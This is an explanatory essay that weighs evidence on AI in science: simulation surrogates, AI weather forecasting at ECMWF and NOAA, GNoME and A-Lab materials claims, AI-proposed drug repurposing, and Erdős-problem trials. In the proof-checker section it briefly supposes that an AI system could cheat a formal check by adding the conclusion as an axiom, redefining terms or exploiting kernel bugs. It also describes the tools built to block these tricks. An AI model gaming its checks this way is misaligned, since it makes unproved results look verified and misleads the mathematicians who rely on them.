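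AI keeps part of its advantage in fairer tests. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) compared neural networks with well-chosen standard programs on three problems: flow through porous ground, a chaotic two-dimensional flow and air pressure on a vehicle. The networks were faster on all three when low to moderate accuracy was enough, but the standard programs did better when high accuracy was needed. On the porous-ground problem, eight times as much training data reduced the network's error only from 0.92% to 0.49%. An engineer screening thousands of car shapes might use the network first and then check the best few with the standard program.

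Huang and Stuart deliberately left out the cost of training, which favours AI. With that cost included, the network saves money only after a certain number of uses:

```
break-even uses = (cost of training examples + cost of training)
                  / (cost of one standard solution − cost of one network run)
```

If each training example takes as much computing time as one standard solution, a network trained on 1,000 examples must answer more than 1,000 new questions before it saves any time. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues found that a network had to be used more than 30,000 times to break even on the porous-ground problem with errors below 1%. They also re-examined a well-known network that answers each question 440 times faster than the standard method, but made the whole job only about 1.5 times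 faster in its developers' showcase application.

The figures that Manso and colleagues collected mix the resources needed to run a model with those needed to train it. The 10,000-fold saving for the gravitational-wave network covers only running it, while the nuclear-fuel comparison is about training time.

The dataset also ends in early 2025, before any of the current models were released. If the trend since 2020 has continued, AI probably beats simulations more often now than it did in the dataset. Manso and colleagues studied methods of analysis, so their results offer little evidence about AI agents that write code, prove theorems or plan experiments.

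### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting avoids many of these problems. Forecasters make their predictions before anyone knows the outcome, and they compare AI with the physical models they already use. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* ranks AI and physical models and updates the scores daily.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts many national weather services use, runs both a physical model and an AI model. The physical model, the IFS, divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how the air moves. The AI model, the AIFS, learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. ECMWF trained one version of the AIFS on 38 years of reconstructed global weather and eight years of more recent data from its forecasting system.

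The simplest score is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so a vague forecast can score better than a specific one. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 80 km/h to the town it hits and leaving the other at 20 km/h. A forecaster who predicts the storm for one town is exactly right half the time and 60 km/h out in both towns the other half, for an overall error of about 42 km/h. A forecaster who never predicts a storm and instead forecasts 50 km/h for both towns has an error of only 30 km/h.

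Forecasters partly deal with this by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slight variations that together give a probability for each outcome. They score it with the continuous ranked probability score:

```
CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx
```

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be x or less, y is the value that occurred, and 1[x ≥ y] equals one when x is at least y and zero otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a forecast gets a low score when it gives high probability to values close to the outcome.

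The AIFS beats the physical model, the IFS, on most of these scores. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors are typically 5–15% smaller in the medium range. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which makes them as accurate as IFS forecasts made half a day to a day closer to the event. The November 2024 upgrade to the IFS improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several per cent and brought the largest gain in some of the ensemble scores from any single upgrade since 2011. The AI gains are therefore large by the standards of the field, but much less dramatic than GraphCast's win on 90% of measures might suggest, because that figure is the share of measures on which GraphCast did better, not the size of the improvement.

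ECMWF put the single-forecast AIFS into routine use in February 2025, and a 51-member ensemble followed that July. It launched the second version of both on 12 May 2026, together with an upgrade to its physical model (ECMWF, 2026). The new version also forecasts waves, with errors in wave height about 10% smaller than the physical model's. The US weather agency, NOAA, has run its own AI model since December 2025. Lee reports that this model needs 0.3% as much computing as the agency's physical model.

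The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while the DeepMind model correctly predicted the Florida Panhandle, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. One storm is weak evidence, but Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, had already reported in September that the model's track forecasts were the most accurate of the year so far in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, ahead of the Hurricane Center's official ones.

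Physical models still forecast some of the most dangerous weather better than AI models do. Lee describes a study from May 2026 in which ECMWF's physical model consistently beat GraphCast and two other AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. All three AI models are older than the current AIFS, which may do better, but any model trained on past weather will have had few examples of record-breaking extremes to learn from.

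The AIFS also predicts the position of tropical cyclones better than the IFS, but predicts their strength less well because it makes them too weak. The IFS, a physical model, also works at a finer resolution. Underestimating cyclone strength may not be a general weakness of AI, since a hurricane researcher told Meszaros that DeepMind's model was among the best in 2025 at predicting both path and strength. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues found that the new single-forecast model produced less smooth and more physically plausible weather, but that this did not directly improve its scores.

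AI forecasts also still depend on the physical model. Each one starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere, which ECMWF makes by combining observations with a short physical forecast. When ECMWF changed the system that produces this estimate for the May 2026 upgrade, the old AIFS's temperature errors near the ground rose by up to 20% in tests, and its developers had to retrain it on the new data. Some of the credit for an accurate AI forecast therefore belongs to the physical model. That may change. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a real-time trial of an AI system that forecasts directly from observations.

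## Predicted materials and biological hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Forecasters can check a weather prediction within days, but chemists learn whether a predicted crystal can exist only when someone tries to make it. They have time to try very few of the crystals that AI now proposes, so materials science has some of the largest counts of AI results and some of the sharpest disputes about what they mean.

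In November 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced the best-known count, 2.2 million new crystals found by Google DeepMind's GNoME system. It described about 380,000 of them as stable.

### What "stable" means

GNoME is a set of neural networks that predict the energy of a crystal. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, generated more than a billion candidates by modifying known crystals and used the networks to discard the unpromising ones. They then calculated the energies of the rest with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons, and trained the networks on the results before the next round. At the start, DFT confirmed fewer than 6% of the structures that the networks predicted to be stable. After six rounds, it confirmed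 more than 80%. The team ran a separate search that started from chemical formulas alone.

A crystal counts as stable here if it cannot lower its energy by changing its structure or breaking up into other known compounds. To test this, chemists plot energy per atom against composition and draw a line, called the convex hull, under the lowest points. Suppose the elements A and B each have an energy of zero, and their only known compound, AB, has an energy of −1 electronvolt (eV) per atom. Four atoms with the formula A₃B could exist as two atoms of pure A and two atoms of AB, with an average energy of −0.5 eV per atom. A new A₃B crystal at −0.4 eV per atom would be 0.1 eV above the hull and could lower its energy by breaking up into A and AB. At −0.6 eV, it would lie below the old hull and count as stable.

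The example also shows why only some of GNoME's 2.2 million structures count as stable. If a search finds A₃B crystals at −0.55, −0.6 and −0.7 eV, all three lie below the old hull, but only the last is on the new one. GNoME's 2.2 million structures were below the hull that researchers had drawn from earlier databases, but only 381,000 were on the hull redrawn to include the new structures. GNoME also displaced at least 5,000 entries that older databases had listed as stable, and later searches may displace some of GNoME's.

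| Count | What it counts | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 billion | Candidate structures | Not yet checked |
| 2.2 million | Structures below the earlier hull | DFT calculation |
| 381,000 | Structures on the redrawn hull | DFT calculation |
| 736 | Structures matching crystals that chemists had made | Laboratory experiment |

The total is sensitive to the cut-off. In August 2024 Google DeepMind extended its public list to materials within a thousandth of an electronvolt (1 meV) per atom of the hull, which raised the number of entries to more than 520,000. That is a tiny margin in real chemistry. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, cite an earlier finding that only about half of the crystals in the ICSD, the main database of known inorganic structures, are on the hull. Most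 of the others are within 67 meV of it. Diamond, for example, lasts even though graphite, another form of carbon, has lower energy.

Chemists may be unable to make a crystal even if it is on the hull. The calculation describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero, while chemists usually make these compounds in a furnace, where the ingredients may react too slowly or turn into something else first. The hull also depends on which competing compounds are already in the database. A crystal's energy doesn't show whether the material would be useful.

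The 736 matches are the best evidence that GNoME's predictions can be right. Chemists made those crystals independently, so their existence isn't due to GNoME. The matches amount to about 0.2% of the 381,000 predicted crystals. This isn't a success rate, because hardly anyone had tried to make the rest, and chemists who tried and failed would not have added an entry to the ICSD.

### Novelty, credibility and utility

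In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the California materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) proposed a stricter test. A predicted material should be credible, meaning that chemists could make it; novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of something known; and supported by some evidence that it is useful. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

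Some entries are hard to believe. Cheetham and Seshadri point to TbSmF₃₀, which contains far more fluorine than the metals could normally hold, some of it as separate fluorine molecules. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, thought most high-school students would recognise another entry, H₂O₁₁, as wrong, according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* But Cheetham and Seshadri found many of the overall compositions credible and thought the approach was sound.

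Cheetham and Seshadri were more critical of the entries' novelty. One entry, a potassium neodymium arsenate, is almost identical to a phosphate that chemists described in 1976, and arsenates often have the same structures as phosphates. They also drew ten entries at random, to avoid relying only on examples they had looked for, and found a known counterpart for every one.

A sample of ten is too small to rule out many new structures. If a tenth of the list had no known counterpart, a random draw of ten would miss all of those entries about 35% of the time, so the list could still hold tens of thousands of them. If half the list had no known counterpart, the chance of missing them all would be only about 0.1%. The sample is therefore good evidence that most entries resemble known compounds, but it gives only a rough idea of how many don't. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves expected the list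 to include some strikingly new compounds.

About 41,700 entries, or 11% of the list, contain one of six radioactive elements. A tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, one of the six, so new actinium compounds are unlikely to be used in batteries. Merchant and colleagues screened their list for uses and picked out 528 promising conductors of lithium ions. Cheetham and Seshadri replied that these compounds contain elements that usually break down too easily to work in a solid battery. They would call a compound a material only once someone has shown that it is useful, and nobody had done that for any compound on the list.

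DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its paper, and that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. It also said that it had deliberately put new elements into known structures to produce many of the entries. This reply is a reasonable defence of the predictions' credibility, but it doesn't address their utility. The disagreement over novelty is partly about what the word means, since a known structure with new elements in it is still a new compound, and sometimes a valuable one.

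GNoME's calculations may be more useful than its list of predicted crystals. Merchant and colleagues used the calculations to train a model of the forces between atoms, which can predict how well a crystal conducts ions without a new quantum calculation for each one. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, told 404 Media that predicting properties might help more than adding compounds, because chemists know the properties of only a fraction of the 50,000 or so inorganic crystals they already have.

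### Ordered predictions of disordered crystals

A recurring error in this work involves compositional disorder. In many crystals, two similar elements share the same set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed salt. According to *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), this disorder is widespread in alloys and ceramics and often essential to how they behave.

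DFT has trouble with disorder because the calculation needs a particular atom at each position in a small repeating block. The program therefore assigns each element its own positions, which produces an ordered crystal. That arrangement may have the lowest energy at absolute zero. At furnace temperatures, however, similar elements usually mix randomly, because there are many more mixed arrangements than ordered ones. The rare-earth metals are so alike that Cheetham and Seshadri consider them virtually certain to mix.

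A known disordered compound can therefore reappear in a database as a new ordered one, and perhaps as several, since a program can order the same elements in different ways. Ordering also lowers a crystal's symmetry, so the error can be detected by comparing symmetry types across the whole list. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry, and they account for about 34% of its entries. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1%. This comparison is stronger evidence than the sample of ten because it covers all 384,870 entries that Cheetham and Seshadri downloaded.

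The error also affects predicted properties. A crystal can turn pressure into voltage only if it has no centre of symmetry, so a program that wrongly treats a crystal's atoms as ordered may predict this ability where it doesn't exist. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (2025), Jakob, Walsh and colleagues trained a model on the ICSD to estimate which entries in databases such as GNoME's would really be disordered. According to a University of Bayreuth press release, the vast majority of materials in one database could have markedly different properties from those predicted. The model may let chemists flag these cases before they spend time on them.

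### The A-Lab

On the day of the GNoME announcement, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Together, the two papers suggested that AI could predict new materials and make them.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory works. A model trained on published recipes proposes ingredients and a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Each crystal structure scatters X-rays at characteristic angles, so software can compare the resulting peaks with those expected from the target material. If the target makes up less than half of the product, another program proposes a new recipe.

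Schoop, Palgrave and their co-authors went through the X-ray results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found at least one of four faults in 35 of the 36 samples that the original paper had classed as full successes:

- In 18 samples, the target's predicted peaks fitted the measurements very poorly.
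- In eight, the team had compared the measurements with a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- In 24, the team had predicted an ordered version of a known disordered compound and had no evidence that the product was ordered.
- In three, the compound was correctly identified but already in the literature.

One of the 24 was Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted ordered crystal should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the measurements showed none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure and mix in any proportion. Their repeating blocks are 4.214 and 4.172 ångströms wide, so the block in a random mixture with three parts magnesium to one part nickel should be about 4.203 ångströms wide, the weighted average. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203. It was almost certainly this mixture, which chemists have studied for years.

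Five others were lead antimony oxides that chemists had reported in disordered form in the 1980s. They are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to Palgrave's early criticisms in December 2023. He posted more data in support of the results and agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do (Chemistry World, 2024).

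In an *Author Correction* published in Nature in January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake and re-examined the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, and reviewers checked the new analysis. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, and the paper's title no longer contains the word "novel".

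In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the point about novelty but not the whole criticism. They count a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version, so the magnesium nickel oxide still qualifies, although the robots needed human help to make it. Leeman and colleagues would count it as a known compound. They also object to the 50% purity threshold, because solid-state chemists normally want a nearly pure sample before they claim a new material.

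Even by its own figures, the A-Lab's success rate depends on whether it is measured by target or by recipe. The A-Lab made 63% of its targets, but only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried worked. Calculations predicted that 50 of the 57 targets were stable and the other seven nearly so, yet the A-Lab failed to make 17. Slow reactions affected 11 of these. Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between calculated stability and success, though they tested only a narrow range of energies.

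Crystals have become very easy to predict, but making them is still a bottleneck. The A-Lab got through about three targets a day. At that pace, a single such laboratory would need around 310 years to try all 381,000 crystals on GNoME's list.

### MatterGen and the compound from 1971

Later systems start from a desired property instead of a list. MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft, proposes crystals that should have a property the user specifies. As a demonstration, its developers specified a resistance to compression, and MatterGen proposed TaCr₂O₆. Collaborators made the compound, and its measured resistance was within about 20% of the target. The tantalum and chromium atoms turned out to be disordered.

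*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) re-examined the crystal structure and found that the compound was not new. Chemists had described it in 1971, with a slightly different formula, and it was in MatterGen's training data.

MatterGen proposed a compound that chemists could make and that came fairly close to the requested property, so the demonstration had some value. But a search through known compounds, the natural baseline, might have done the same. Because the compound wasn't new, the result can't show that MatterGen finds useful materials outside its training data, which was the reason for building it. One compound also doesn't establish how often MatterGen's other proposals are new.

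### Predicting which crystals chemists can make

Chemists who can test only a few predictions need to know which ones to try. Several research groups have trained models to predict whether a crystal can be made, but the models have very few negative examples to learn from, because chemists seldom publish failures and a compound missing from the literature may be one that nobody has tried to make.

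This also makes the models hard to test. Their developers report that the models correctly identify roughly 80–90% of the materials that chemists have made, but a model that classified every material as possible to make would score 100% on this measure.

Schlesinger and colleagues tested four such models in a different way. They first worked out what successful syntheses have in common, using 2,495 published recipes for metal oxides. For each recipe, they calculated a score:

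```
Γ = w₀ΔG + w₁C₁ + w₂C₂
```

ΔG is the change in energy when the ingredients form the target, and it is more negative for more favourable reactions. C₁ compares the target with the product most likely to form in its place. C₂ measures how readily the finished target would react with leftover ingredients. The w terms are weights, and a low score is good.

The score reflects how strongly a recipe's ingredients tend to form other compounds, which distance above the hull does not measure. The lanthanum compounds LaGaO₃ and LaNb₃O₉ are almost equally far above the hull, at 33 and 31 meV per atom. But their published recipes score 40 and 102, because the ingredients of LaNb₃O₉ have a strong tendency to form a different compound.

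Of the successful recipes, 92% scored below 100 meV per atom. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore considered a material unlikely to be makeable if even its best recipe scored above 100, or if it was more than 100 meV above the hull. They applied these limits to 2,673 hypothetical oxides from another generative model and compared the results with the four models' predictions:

| Method | Share judged makeable |
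|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | 77% |
| SynCoTrain | 72% |
| PU-CGCNN | 50% |
| SynthNN | 14% |
| Both energy limits | 16% |

Three of the models seem to greatly overestimate how many materials can be made. They classified between 39% and 66% of the materials more than 200 meV above the hull as makeable, although making any of those would be exceptional. Another model classified 98% of the whole set as makeable. SynthNN did much better, possibly because it was trained on a wider range of unrealistic formulas.

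Nobody has tried to make these 2,673 materials, so the 16% is a prediction. The recipe for LaNb₃O₉ worked despite scoring just above 100, so the limits aren't strict. They also describe reactions between solid powders, and chemists can make some compounds in solution that they can't make in a furnace. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that current models probably add nothing to ordinary energy calculations, which take at most hours per material, while an experiment takes days.

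After a material is synthesized, someone still has to show that it does a job better than materials already on sale. Evidence on that step is limited, and MIT has disavowed the best-known study of it, which concerned a company's materials laboratory.

### Drug hypotheses tested in cells

Biologists can avoid the problem of synthesis by asking AI for new uses of existing drugs. They still have to find out whether a drug has the predicted effect and whether that effect would help a patient. Nature published two such cases on 19 May 2026, both from systems in which several AI agents divide the work.

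Google's Co-Scientist uses agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, then refine the best. Its developers used it to look for drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to BestHub's *AI Scientific Assistants Rise*, experts reviewed the proposals, and the drugs chosen for testing included binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin. In several leukaemia cell lines, these drugs worked at very low concentrations and affected other cells less. In one cell line, some new drug combinations were also more effective than the drugs' separate effects would suggest.

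Here the AI supplied the ideas, while people chose the disease, reviewed the candidates and did the laboratory work. The three drugs were already well known. Binimetinib and pacritinib are cancer drugs, so their ability to harm cancer cells isn't very surprising. Judging how much Co-Scientist added would require knowing what share of randomly picked cancer drugs would have passed the same test. If one in five would, three random picks would include at least one success about half the time.

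A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish could still be too dangerous at the dose a patient would need. Cerivastatin, for example, lowered cholesterol, but its maker withdrew it in 2001 after patients died from muscle damage.

Co-Scientist also received the highest scores for novelty and impact when experts rated answers to 11 open biomedical questions without knowing who or what had written them. This suggests that specialists find its ideas interesting, but no one had yet tested them.

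The other system, Robin, comes from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse and covers more of the research cycle. It looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues' *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2026) describes how Robin searched the literature, planned the experimental strategy, analysed the data and proposed follow-up experiments, while people carried out the experiments. One candidate was ripasudil, an eye drug that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The team tested Robin's ideas in cells taken directly from human tissue. Robin then used gene activity measurements from a follow-up experiment to suggest how the treatment might work. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) notes that, according to the team, Robin produced all the hypotheses and data figures in the paper's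 main text.

Robin is better evidence than Co-Scientist that AI can connect the stages of a project, because it used the results of one experiment to plan the next. Their medical claims are about equally preliminary. Ripasudil is already used in the eye, which would probably make a trial easier to start but doesn't show that the drug slows macular degeneration.

Both systems also ran on models that are now old. According to Nature, Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, and Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Current models may well propose better ideas, but the cells needed to test them would still take just as long to grow.

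### How much one confirmed case proves

Robin is a single confirmed case, which is enough to show that an AI system can propose a treatment, interpret the first results and suggest a sensible next experiment.

A published success is much weaker evidence about how often an AI system succeeds than about whether the one tested idea works. Suppose that only 1% of a system's ideas work, and that 300 laboratories each test one. There is a 95% chance that at least one laboratory will have a success to publish, and its paper could look the same as a paper about a system that is usually right. To tell them apart, readers would need to know the results from the other 299 laboratories.

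Despite its faults, the A-Lab paper is more informative than the drug cases because it listed every target, including the ones that failed, so critics could recount the successes and dispute individual results. An equivalent biological study would fix the list of candidates in advance, test them all alongside drugs chosen by experts and drugs chosen at random, and publish every result. It would also record the money and specialists' time spent, because testing twenty ideas that each take a month of laboratory work is not worthwhile if an expert would have reached the same drug on the third try.

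## Registers of mathematical problems solved with AI

Mathematicians can come closer than biologists to running a study in which they choose the candidates in advance and publish every result. They have long public lists of open problems, an attempt can cost a few hundred dollars rather than take months in a laboratory, and a computer can check the resulting proof.

Counting solved problems is much harder when a computer can't check the proofs. Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, which challenged AI users to prove ten results that the mathematicians had proved but not yet published. *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, in Scientific American, quotes one of them, Lauren Williams of Harvard, who said that a model will offer a solution 90% of the time and sound confident about it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, glanced over many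 of the answers and found them largely bogus. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that thirty experts refereed 39 submissions from four AI systems in the second round. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, but experts would have to referee a new set of answers for every new model.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean is a proof assistant, and most people who write proofs in it build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean's kernel is the core program that checks each step of a proof. Once the kernel accepts a proof, any remaining error must be in the statement, the axioms or the software.

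Formal statements of problems are easy to get wrong. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who forgets this can write a version of a conjecture that is false for a trivial reason, and an AI system searching for any valid disproof may well find that reason. The disproof would be valid in Lean, but the original conjecture would still be open.

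The original wording of a problem may also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a study in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on a problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. The agent disproved the statement on one reading and proved it on another, and a third reading is still open.

An AI system could also cheat, for instance by adding the conclusion as an axiom or by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, blocks both tricks by allowing only Lean's three standard axioms and requiring every definition behind the statement to match a trusted copy.

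That leaves bugs in the kernel itself. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year, and that people found a spate of them in Lean and other proof assistants. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Lean now has 36 checkers, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a formal proof of its correctness.

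A count of Lean proofs can also make AI look worse than it is, because it will miss some correct arguments that are hard to write in Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a famous question about distances between points with an 18-page proof in ordinary language. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

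### The Erdős register

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left so many open problems that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, set up a website to catalogue them. By September 2026, it held 1,217 problems, of which 652 were still unsolved. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a companion page that records what AI has contributed. It separates five kinds of contribution:

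- New solution: an AI system proves the result, and nobody has found an earlier proof.
- Rediscovery: an AI system proves the result, but someone then finds it in the literature.
- Collaboration: people and AI work out the proof together.
- Literature search: an AI tool finds a published solution that the website had missed.
- Formalisation: an AI system translates a known proof into Lean.

Tao warns against comparing raw counts. The problems range from minor curiosities to central questions in their fields, people seldom report failed attempts, and "open" sometimes means only that nobody has looked hard for a solution.

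Scientific American reported, based on Tao's page, that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column between October 2025 and early 2026. The tools helped mostly by searching the literature. Mehtaab Sawhney, then at Columbia University, had started by asking ChatGPT about problem 339, which looked too easy to be open, and ChatGPT pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems. Google's Gemini found the answer to another in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper.

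In many other cases, AI combined existing theorems into a new or improved proof, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, it produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input. The reported total could therefore be about 100 or about two, depending on which cases are counted. The literature searches added no new theorems, but they were still useful because mathematicians gain little from a solution they can't find.

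A single entry can need several qualifications. Tao called problem 728 a milestone because AI solved it "more or less autonomously". The system had received some feedback on an earlier attempt, and the website's users had to reconstruct what Erdős probably meant. People had found similar results with similar proofs in the literature, but not the result itself. In most previous cases, someone had later found a published solution, so the number of solutions counted as new can fall as people search the literature further.

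The register also counts hard and easy problems equally. Bloom and his co-author Adamczewski write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. One exception was problem 1196, which Liam Price, an amateur, gave to GPT-5.4 Pro with no other information, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). People had worked on it for 60 years, mostly using probability theory. The model proved it in less than a page by a different method. By August 2026, Bloom estimated that AI had solved perhaps three to five Erdős problems of the highest calibre.

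### Trials with a fixed list of problems

Adamczewski and Bloom report that Tao, in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, criticised most of the evidence on AI in mathematics because companies and users announce successes but not failures. They often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance as well. A fixed list of problems deals with the missing failures, and several groups have now tried one:

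| Trial | Attempted | Successes | Rate | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 67 problems | 23 | 34% | Any improvement on the best known result |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% | A Lean proof or disproof |
| FrontierMath Erdős, best model | 68 conjectures | 2 | 3% | A Lean proof or disproof for $300 or less |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems | 372 | 9% | A full or partial solution |

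The rates aren't comparable, because the problems, budgets and standards all differ. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, was held to the easiest standard. Of 67 problems, it improved slightly on the best known result for 23 and matched it for another 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. However, no single expert knows all the areas the problems came from.

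The second trial used all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and others had translated into Lean by then, including variants and parts of problems. The nine successes came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

FrontierMath Erdős is the most carefully controlled of the four. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI, a research group, gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

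The score of two depends on the budget. GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1 in the same run, but the attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out. Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest of n such numbers could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can fall below any fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, if n is large enough.

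Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. It solved five of the 68 at least once:

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

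These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Counting only the successful attempts would give a far lower figure, because it would leave out 172 failed attempts on 56 other conjectures. The benchmark run cost less, at roughly $10,000 per solution, which is modest for an important open problem.

Other people soon solved more of the problems. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release. That count combines everyone's successes, with or without AI, so it is not a score for any one model. Nobody knows how many attempts failed.

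OpenAI published that release on 6 October. It contained 722 papers on 372 problems, and OpenAI disclosed that it had given its model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, which makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, though people still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

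The results also depend on one another. One of the most important is a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would undermine it too.

The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost about as much as a successful one, the full cost was about 11 times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Even that would often be less than a mathematician's monthly salary.

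Mathematicians increasingly use AI in work that no register of solved problems would include. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

The gains also vary within mathematics. In May, Bloom told Physics World that he knew of nothing interesting that AI had done in category theory, a very abstract field. OpenAI's October release covered most broad areas of mathematics, so that gap may be closing. But all these trials test whether AI can answer questions that people have already asked. Litt has written that he often finds it much harder to come up with the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it, and no trial in the table measures that ability.

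### The major results of 2026

Early in the year, Scientific American described AI as nowhere near solving major open problems. Five results since then have made that description outdated. They differ considerably in how people checked them and how much people contributed.

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His unit distance conjecture was that this number could grow only very slightly faster than n, as it does for points in a suitable square grid. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had used ideas from algebraic number theory to find arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, and the 1.2-million-line Lean version followed. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

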